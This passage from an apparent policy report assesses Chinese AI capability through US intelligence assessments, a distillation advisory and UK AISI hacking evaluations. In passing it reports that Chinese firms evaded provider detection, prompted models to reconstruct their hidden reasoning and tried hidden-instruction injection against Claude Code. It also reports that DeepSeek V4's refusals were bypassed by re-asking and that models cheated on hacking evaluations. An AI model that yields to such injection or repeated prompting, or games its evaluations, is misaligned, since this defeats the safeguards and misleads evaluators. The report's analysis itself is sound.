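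An unreleased Chinese model would matter more, because the Chinese frontier would be higher than CAISI's chart shows. However, CAISI counts from release dates, which could understate the gap by about a month if, as scaling01 argues, American companies test for safety more thoroughly before release. The two errors partly cancel, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out much of what China is trying to do. Two weeks before CAISI published its evaluation of V4, Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Chinese models were behind by "several months or more". Chan added that Chinese policymakers were focusing on other races, such as making models cheaper to run, getting businesses to use them and building them into robots and cars. China could win any of these races with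 models that are eight months behind.

CAISI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of the overall lag. Its trend chart for Kimi K3 covered only hacking, used a single benchmark to place the model and did not give the lag in months. Meanwhile, Chinese developers have kept releasing models. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's new small model had solved 74.2 per cent of a software engineering benchmark, just ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that by late October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI has not said how either of these models does on PortBench.

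## What US intelligence agencies report on China's AI, 2025 and 2026

The US intelligence agencies publish little about Chinese AI, and most of it is more general than CAISI's work. In a public judgement given to Congress, they called China "the most capable competitor" but gave no figure for the gap. Six weeks later, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. Three security agencies published a much more detailed advisory in September 2026, but it covered how Chinese companies had improved their models rather than how good the models were.

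### Two threat assessments

Congress requires a public assessment of worldwide threats every year, and the National Intelligence Council prepares it with the other agencies. The table compares the passages on China's AI in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) and *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026).

| Subject | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for 2030 | China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power | China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader |
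| China's standing | A boom in generative AI; Chinese firms already lead in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance | The most capable competitor, driving adoption at scale at home and abroad |
| Military use | The army "probably" plans to use language models for deception, fake news and false personas; China is pursuing intelligent weapons | AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts, with no country named |
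| Chips | China makes 7-nanometre chips but will struggle to mass-produce good ones without better machines | Advanced chips matter to all the leading powers; China wants to depend less on the United States |
| Propaganda | Pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 | Not covered in the AI section |

US intelligence agencies gave AI its own section in their 2026 report, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent than in the previous two years' reports. But the agencies were less specific about China. They no longer described the Chinese army's plans for language models or gave details about chip production, and much of the new text would apply to any country.

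Defense One also noted that the 2026 report and hearing barely covered AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which senior officials had raised at the 2024 hearing. Between the two hearings, the administration dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation, which may explain the change. A reader can't tell whether the agencies thought the threat had shrunk or just stopped writing about it publicly.

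Neither AI passage names a Chinese company or model, although the 2025 report came out two months after DeepSeek's R1 set off a stock market sell-off. Neither estimates how far China is behind or how much computing capacity it has. The 2025 report's details on chips are about those used in phones and cryptocurrency mining, so they are little help in judging China's supply of chips for training AI.

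Gabbard (2026), then director of national intelligence, said in a prepared statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee that "even if China does completely overtake the U.S.," adopting AI at scale would pose risks. The sentence makes more sense with a "not" after "does", so the wording may be a mistake. If it isn't, the country's most senior intelligence official raised the possibility that China would completely overtake the U.S. without saying how likely that was.

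In her written statement for the same hearing, Gabbard blamed unnamed "cyber actors" for an extortion campaign in August 2025 that used an AI tool. Defense One reported that she had described the campaign as run by China. That is a stronger claim than the one in her written statement, though she may have made it aloud.

### What "probably" means

The agencies take their probability words from a 2015 directive on analytic standards. "Almost certainly" means 95 to 99 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, "likely" or "probably" 55 to 80, and "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, with matching terms for less likely events. When the agencies wrote that the Chinese army "probably" planned to use language models for deception, they allowed a 20 to 45 per cent chance that it had no such plan, though many readers would take the sentence as close to fact.

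The "almost certainly" in the 2025 report is less impressive than it looks, because the Chinese government published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Secret reporting might show how seriously China's leaders take the plan, but it wasn't needed to establish that the plan existed. Whether China will succeed is much harder to judge, and neither AI passage gives a probability.

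The 2026 section on AI uses none of the directive's terms. It states China's aim as fact. The phrase "most capable competitor" ranks China above America's other rivals but doesn't show whether it is one month or three years behind the United States.

Analysts also report how much *confidence* they have in a judgement, which is separate from its probability. An analyst who thinks an event is likely on the word of a single doubtful source should report low confidence. Under the directive, analysts should not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. Neither AI passage gives a confidence level, so readers without access to secret material can't tell whether the judgement about the Chinese army came from a stolen plan or from a few articles in military journals.

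### How the agencies reach a judgement

The president first approves broad subjects for intelligence work, and the director of national intelligence turns them into a ranked list, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides how the agencies use their satellites, linguists and money. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the director to give foreign AI priority. A priority can work in a field where models appear every few weeks if it is as broad as "Chinese frontier developers", but one written for a single model would be out of date before the agencies had collected much.

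Agencies then collect intelligence, and some methods are much faster than others. An agency can point a satellite at a new data centre within days, but it may need years to recruit someone inside a company. The slow methods add little about released models, because CAISI can test those itself. A source who knows what a developer will release next month would be much more useful, and could have given Washington time to prepare for R1.

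Analysts then have to separate what their sources reported from what they infer, and consider other explanations. Software is speeding up some of this work. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. Faster reading helps analysts get through the many Chinese papers and company filings, but it helps less with judgements such as whether a high score on a public mathematics test means anything.

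Coordination, in which the agencies argue over the wording, catches mistakes but is slow, which makes it the step least suited to AI. The 2026 assessment used information up to 14 March. Over the next four months, Chinese developers released V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The assessment was too general for any of these releases to prove it wrong.

An agency that still disagrees can record a dissent. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly rejected the majority's view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Dissents are well suited to assessments of AI because they take little extra time and show readers when the evidence is thin.

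Public versions often leave out such disagreement, however. In the 2025 assessment, ODNI reported that the CIA considered a research-related origin of COVID-19 more likely than a natural one, but left out that the CIA held this view with low confidence and that some other agencies had leaned the other way. ODNI reported no disagreement in the AI passages of either year's assessment. Either the agencies agreed on everything they wrote about Chinese AI, or ODNI removed their differences before publication.

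### The advisory of 8 September 2026

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, unrelated to CAISI) issued a joint advisory accusing six named Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* give the details by company.

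| Company | What the agencies alleged |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, to produce training data |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025; 18 American models in all, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of models' step-by-step reasoning and of training data; attempts to feed hidden instructions to the coding agent Claude Code |
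| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also alleged that the companies avoided detection by opening fraudulent accounts, spreading requests over many providers, and using middlemen who strip out information that identifies customers. A grey market of "transfer stations" passed on requests from places where the American companies don't offer service. When a provider blocked one route, the system automatically switched to another.

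American developers usually hide most of a model's intermediate reasoning, partly because it is good material for training other models. The Chinese companies allegedly worked around this by asking a model to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. This account may differ from the model's real reasoning, but another model trained on it can still learn from it.

These allegations are specific enough for the American companies to check against their own records. The Next Web and CyberScoop describe no account data that an independent researcher could examine, and the companies that hold such data compete with the accused. CyberScoop lists Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and a model it calls "R3", but Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about six months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later DeepSeek models.

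The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as the analysts' directive defines it, they saw a 55 to 80 per cent chance that the government knew. CyberScoop summarised their position as tacit encouragement without direction, a stronger claim, because a government can know about something without encouraging it.

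The advisory mainly addressed American AI developers. The agencies advised them to detect and block distillation, change how their models respond to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies also wanted help from cloud providers and resellers of model access. The advisory carried no restriction on sharing, and it also reached organizations that can do very little about distillation. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed it on to water utilities within two days.

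The agencies suggested that providers subtly alter the output they give suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objected that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This would be serious for anyone who relies on a model for medical or engineering work, and providers could avoid it by closing suspicious accounts instead. The agencies probably prefer silent changes because a distiller who notices a blocked account will open another.

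Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the Americans, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). Scholars writing for Fudan University interpreted the earlier American accusations as the start of a new round of technology controls, prompted by unease about China's open models.

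The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a normal method, which developers routinely use to make small versions of their own models. But this doesn't answer the charge, which concerns fake accounts and the breach of terms of use.

### How much distillation explains

The three agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. Edwards (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* that the agencies credited it with narrowing the performance gap and cutting the cost of research and computing. They also noted that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

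Other informed people give distillation a smaller role. In a November Reuters report, an unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The report drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike who has no obvious reason to play down Chinese theft, called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

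Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the first formal government accusation in a memo on 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also doubted distilled models would hold up. That doubt is in tension with the September advisory. If distilled models are fragile imitations, distillation can't explain much real progress, though it could explain good scores on familiar tests.

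Developers use data generated by other models late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, and a small amount can have a large effect at that stage. In January 2025, DeepSeek turned much smaller models into good reasoners with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. Ten billion tokens of output from American models could therefore matter, even though they would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3.

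The best test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the American answers and compare the results. Only the developers could do that, and they have no reason to publish what they find. A weaker test will be possible if American companies block most distillation. If distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, the lag should then grow within a few releases. On the present evidence, calling distillation "one important factor" is easier to defend than calling it "the main reason", because the first claim doesn't require knowing how well the Chinese companies would have done on their own.

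The answer also affects how much export controls can achieve. Reuters points out that distillation could weaken US limits on chip sales, because Chinese developers can draw on the abilities of models trained on someone else's chips. They still need many chips of their own to train a large model and serve its users.

### Who does the work

The public record identifies a few of the units that follow foreign technology but doesn't show how many of their staff work on Chinese AI. In 2021 the CIA created its China Mission Center and a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, along with a fellowship to bring in technical experts for a year or two. NSA's *The Next Wave* (2025) describes the agency's AI Security Center as a group of specialists in cybersecurity, mathematics and AI who help secure the AI in national security systems and the defence industry; measuring Chinese models isn't the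 centre's main purpose.

Congress may widen that role. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), reported in May, has a section on additional functions for the centre. Most of the nearby sections cover the agencies' own use of AI, such as in choosing military targets, rather than China's capabilities.

Meanwhile, the government cut back on long-range analysis. In March 2025, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close its Office of Net Assessment and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities. *Net assessment* compares two sides' strengths and weaknesses over many years, including how each is likely to respond to the other. For AI, it would cover chips, electricity, talent, military adoption and the models themselves, more than any single benchmark or satellite image can show.

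In August 2025 Gabbard disbanded the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote the *Global Trends* reports. ODNI accused the group of breaking analytic standards in its latest draft to promote a political agenda. The closure, which added to wider cuts at ODNI, removed a team whose job was to consider where a technology might be in 2040. Much of the agencies' remaining work was about the coming year.

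Technical hiring is even harder to follow. Press reports in May 2025 described plans to cut about 1,200 posts at the CIA over several years and thousands more at other agencies, including the NSA, but didn't give the number of technical posts. The agencies compete with AI companies that can pay a good researcher many times a federal salary, and a new recruit may wait many months for a security clearance. Some people will accept the lower pay and the wait for the sake of the mission, but probably not enough to staff every agency that needs them.

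### Secret sources and open ones

Most of what an outsider would need to judge the agencies' work is classified, including where Chinese AI ranks among their priorities, how many analysts work on it, what they believe about China's chip stocks and unreleased models, which agencies dissented, and how often earlier judgements proved right. The government publishes total intelligence spending but not the share that goes to AI. Readers therefore can't tell whether the threat assessments are vague because the agencies know little or because they are protecting what they know.

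The case for relying on the agencies is that public tests cover only public models. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China also runs non-public models, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Only secret intelligence collection is likely to reveal such models or what China's leaders intend to do with them.

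In its 2026 assessment, ODNI acknowledged that technologies with both civilian and military uses make progress in weapons programmes harder to detect. The same difficulty applies to language models, though the passage isn't about them.

Supporters of open sources can cite distillation as an example. Just Security recounts that Microsoft's researchers noticed people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accusations in February 2026, and Google's threat researchers documented similar attempts against Gemini. The three agencies issued their advisory seven months after the OpenAI and Anthropic reports. They may have known earlier and not said so publicly, but the warning came late for an AI company trying to protect its models. The advisory added a combined account of six companies and a judgement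 about Beijing's awareness.

Outside researchers have also done well on military use, where the agencies should have the greatest advantage. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* drew on Chinese research papers. A Reuters review in July, carried by MyJoyOnline and based partly on papers that Jamestown had collected, found that researchers linked to the Chinese army widely use distillation. The agencies told the public less than this about the army's AI in March 2026. But research papers don't show whether soldiers have the technology that researchers are trying to develop, and some authors exaggerate to win funding.

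China can also restrict access to open sources. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from part of its collection. If Beijing further restricts papers, procurement notices and model weights, analysts outside the agencies will work much more slowly, while the agencies can still try to steal what China no longer publishes.

There is good evidence that groups outside the intelligence agencies are faster at assessing released models. Epoch AI and CAISI measure a new model within days or weeks and reach similar estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models. Whether outsiders are as accurate on everything else is impossible to check without the agencies' secret judgements. The two groups work best together, and ODNI seemed to recognise this in 2025, when it credited "foreign and external partners and experts" with helping to prepare the threat assessment.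 In 2026 it mentioned only the intelligence agencies and the rest of the US government. The change of wording doesn't prove that ODNI stopped consulting outsiders, though it had announced in August 2025 that it was closing the External Research Council, which brought in outside experts.

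## British and other allied assessments, and the joint test of Kimi K3

Britain's published work on Chinese AI is narrower than the American threat assessments but much more precise. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability. It then tested Kimi K3 with CAISI. Most other allied governments have concentrated on whether a Chinese app would keep their officials' data safe.

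### UK AISI's place in government and its access to models

UK AISI is part of the science department, so it answers to the technology secretary, not the intelligence services. On hacking, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses and is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. UK AISI's directors can also write directly to the prime minister, as they did on 29 November 2026. 10 Downing Street published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day.

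The British government gave the taskforce that became UK AISI £100 million in 2023, and the institute has since reported funding of £66 million a year. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

However, funding doesn't guarantee UK AISI access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, and Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. The White House dropped the request after 17 days.

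An interruption like this also affects what Britain can learn about Chinese AI. UK AISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission. But to measure how far that model is behind the leading American ones, it needs results from those too, and only their developers can switch off the safeguards that would otherwise hide some of their abilities.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

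*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was UK AISI's first public estimate of this gap. The testers chose DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. The study compares open models with closed ones, but because both open models are Chinese, it also serves as an estimate of how far China lags behind America, leaving aside any closed Chinese model that might be better.

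UK AISI used two kinds of test. Its narrow tasks each measure a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The study used 70 of them. A technically minded beginner could solve 18, while the eight hardest require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The other test was a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that the model must attack on its own from start to finish. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in. Each model generally had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

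| Model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Lag | Closest closed model on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |

The headline figure of four to seven months slightly understates V4's lag. On the range, V4 did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. V4 was therefore at least seven months behind on the range, and probably more.

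The result for GLM-5.2 on the narrow tasks is the best supported of the four. It held at all four levels of difficulty, and CAISI had separately found, using different tests, that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. UK AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

Both open models did relatively worse on the range. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, took this as a sign that open models can look strong on familiar tasks but generalise less well than closed ones. That may be right, but UK AISI considers its range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled,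 which fits either explanation.

The gap also appears to have narrowed, and UK AISI estimates it at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate comes from internal tests, and the institute did not publish the models' names or scores, so outsiders can't check how much of the change comes from better models and how much from a different selection. The newer group contains only two models, so the trend is plausible but not firmly established.

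UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, because its staff made no special effort to find the prompts and tools that suit them best. A criminal group that relied on one model for months would have good reason to make that effort, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than the study found. The institute also warned against applying the result to abilities other than hacking.

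A lag in months is easier to interpret alongside the pace at which leading models are improving. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking tasks by the time a human expert needs, and estimates the longest tasks that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability. As of February 2026, that length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At this pace, a model four or five months behind can manage tasks about half as long as the leaders can. The estimate is rough because UK AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest.

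Two American models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted. UK AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available to everyone without safeguards. If the four-to-seven-month lag applied to the April models, that time would have ended between August and November 2026. UK AISI added that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight developers can repeat so large a jump.

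The study also found that the Chinese models were cheap to use for attacks. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. An attacker could run V4 about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs would help only if V4 failed by chance, not because it couldn't do a step at all. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle. V4 sometimes refused a narrow task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

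### The joint test of Kimi K3

In 2024, UK AISI and CAISI agreed to test models together and share access to them, and that autumn they jointly tested American models before release. They later ran only two joint tests on Kimi K3, a Chinese model: ExploitBench (the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 software) and The Last Ones. The table combines figures from UK AISI and CAISI with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

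| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | none | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

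Kimi K3 never reached ExploitBench's last milestone, arbitrary code execution (running any program on the target), so its score of 32 per cent came entirely from partial progress. The leading American models built a complete attack for about half the flaws. Their lead at the hardest part of the work was therefore much larger than the scores of 76 and 32 per cent suggest.

Kimi K3's average on The Last Ones includes the attempt that reached step 32, so the other nine stopped at around step 15 on average, roughly halfway. Kimi K3's result was still a clear advance on GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier and had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then.

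### Far behind, and able to attack alone

News reports emphasized different parts of these results. The Decoder led with the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, which American officials also cited. TechInformed led with the completed attack on a simulated company. Both are fair summaries, because the gap describes Kimi K3's average performance relative to other models, while one completed attack is enough to show that it can do that particular job at all.

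A model can be far behind the leaders and still be dangerous if the leaders are well past the point where the danger starts. Four closed models had completed The Last Ones before Kimi K3 did. The first, Mythos Preview, did so in April 2026, only a little over three months before Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was much less reliable at it than the best American models, but it could still threaten a company with a badly defended network.

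Attackers can also try again. If Kimi K3 succeeds in one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

for ten attempts, and about 90 per cent for 22. The real rate is very uncertain, however. One success in ten attempts is compatible with anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

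Repetition is also easier in a simulation than in a real company, which might throw the attacker out after an early failure. The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". They also limited it to cases where someone directs the model to attack and provides the initial access, so "unaided" refers only to the 32 steps that follow.

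The averages are more useful for judging the competition with China, but hospitals and local councils have more reason to care about the one completed attack. Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence, which is unlikely to stop criminals.

### How much the Kimi K3 results can bear

UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of American and Chinese models' hacking ability over time, using an approach similar to the IRT method CAISI had applied to V4. Kimi K3's position depends on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so the testers gave it a wider margin of error. But a statistical margin doesn't fully account for attacking a browser being a specialised skill. A model could be poor at it and good at, say, finding badly configured servers, and its position on the chart would then be too low.

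ExploitBench could also miss rare successes. The zero for arbitrary code execution comes from 41 samples, one for each flaw, whereas Kimi K3 had ten attempts at The Last Ones. If it had made only one, the testers would probably have reported that it couldn't finish the range.

The limit of 100 million tokens per attempt probably lowered the results on the range. UK AISI had found earlier that models would likely keep improving beyond that limit, and that recent models gained the most from higher limits. Because all the models tested were recent, it is hard to know whether a higher limit would have widened or narrowed the gap between them, but it would almost certainly have made Kimi K3 look more dangerous in absolute terms.

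Switching off the American models' system-level safeguards was the right choice for comparing what the models can do, but the results are a less helpful guide to what a criminal could do with the American models in July 2026, because the public versions had those safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack the testers asked for. The difference in how much Kimi K3 and the best American models could help a criminal was therefore smaller than the gap in the table, and Kimi K3 may well have been more useful to someone who couldn't get past the American safeguards.

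Models also sometimes cheat by finding a shortcut to the answer, which gets them credit for a skill they didn't use. Two days before the joint assessment, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The Kimi K3 assessment doesn't report how often models cheated, or whether cheating affected some models more than others.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would give a model trained on them few good examples of hacking. This explanation fits Kimi K3's results, but GLM-5.2's results are evidence against it. American agencies have also accused GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, of distilling Claude, yet CAISI's comparisons put the model about four months behind in hacking and six months behind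 overall. If blocked answers were the main cause, GLM-5.2 should be further behind in hacking than it is overall.

UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. They updated the page on 12 August, after the model's weights were released, but it still covers only the two tests. As of 26 October, UK AISI's blog did not list the fuller study of Kimi K3 that the institute had planned, so the public evidence on the model's hacking came mostly from one week in July.

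### What other allies tested and banned

Other governments moved faster than Britain on Chinese AI, but after DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, they mostly wanted to know what it did with the information people typed into it. Testers can study this by reading the privacy policy and watching which servers the app contacts, without measuring how capable the model is.

Two South Korean agencies examined DeepSeek. One of them, the National Intelligence Service, said in February 2025 that the app collected users' typing patterns, which can identify a person, and could send chat records to servers belonging to Chinese companies. It also found that DeepSeek's answers changed with the language of the question. For example, the chatbot gave Korea as the origin of kimchi when asked in Korean and China when asked in Chinese. Several ministries, including those for defence and foreign affairs,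 blocked the service on their computers.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, investigated separately. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country in mid-February during the investigation, though existing users could keep using the app. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. It also found that DeepSeek had passed the text of users' questions to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the questions and changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed at the end of the month. This is one of the few cases in which a government's findings changed what a Chinese developer did.

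Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, published a broader review in November 2025. The bureau and two police and investigation bodies checked five Chinese apps against 15 indicators of how a mobile app treats personal data. Alibaba's Tongyi failed 11 of them, ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao 10 each, Baidu's Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. DeepSeek, the app that other governments had worried about most, did best but still failed more than half.

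The bureau also reported that some of the apps' answers described Taiwan as governed by Beijing, and that the apps avoided words such as "democracy" and "Tiananmen". On capability, it found that the apps could write code for attacking networks. It gave no success rate and no comparison with American models, many of which could also write such code if someone got round their safeguards. The bureau advised the public not to download any of the five apps. Taiwan had already barred public bodies from using DeepSeek early in the year.

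In July 2025 the Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, issued a formal warning about DeepSeek's products, and the government banned them from the state administration. The agency cited weak protection of data in transit, the amount of data DeepSeek collects, and Chinese laws that can oblige companies to help the state. It exempted open-weight DeepSeek models that people run locally with no connection to the company's servers. The exemption makes sense for data security, since a model with no connection can't send anything to China, but it doesn't address the slanted answers or the ease of hijacking that CAISI later found in the weights themselves.

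Australia banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government devices on 4 February 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. The head of the Department of Home Affairs ordered the ban after considering an unpublished threat analysis. The country had no AI testing laboratory at the time, and its AI Safety Institute was still being set up in May 2026, according to the Australian Government.

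Governments didn't need to test the models' capabilities before imposing these bans, because a weak model can expose a ministry's documents as easily as a strong one, and a government can usually find another chatbot for its staff. But none of the four reviews would help a government estimate how soon criminals will have better hacking tools or judge whether export controls are working. For those questions, most allies depend on what Britain and the United States publish or pass on.

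### Sharing methods and sharing results

Allied testers share methods mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Taiwan is not a member, and the Czech Republic takes part only through the European Union.

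Not all members describe the network's purpose the same way. Britain presents it as a way to improve the science of testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A shared method can serve both aims, but a member such as Kenya, which may want to buy Chinese models, could reasonably prefer the aim of improving the science.

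The network has published three joint testing exercises, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025, a larger group tested models in several languages and on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the third exercise, in July 2025, in which nine members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They worked in languages including Korean, Mandarin, Hindi and Kiswahili. The United States did not take part, and the network seems to have published no exercise since.

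The exercises were mainly about how to test, not ranking countries' models. They still matter for judging Chinese AI, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu, and CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking differed greatly between Chinese and English.

In July 2026 the members completed their first guide to good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) recommends always scoring different models' answers by the same rules, but allows testers to vary the prompts when they are measuring each model's best performance. It also recommends checking whether a benchmark has become too easy to separate the best models. The advice on prompts supports the use of Z.ai's special prompt in CAISI's mathematics tests, and is a reason to doubt comparisons that give every model identical software whether or not it suits them.

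However, the guide does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results. The Kimi K3 assessment consisted almost entirely of agent and safeguard tests, and the argument over it was about how to interpret the results. The network plans to work on agents next. Until it does, two allied laboratories could both follow the guide and still report quite different figures for the same model's hacking ability, only because one allowed the model more tokens.

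Much less is known about how allies share results. The most visible example is the Kimi K3 assessment, which both institutes published. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the two countries agreed in May 2026 that their institutes would share information on the capabilities of leading models, but the published outline describes this as an aim and sets no deadline. Britain kept its 2025 measurements of open-weight models internal until it summarised them in July 2026, and neither government has said whether allies saw them earlier. Intelligence agencies exchange secrets under their own, much older arrangements, and what they tell one another about Chinese AI is classified.

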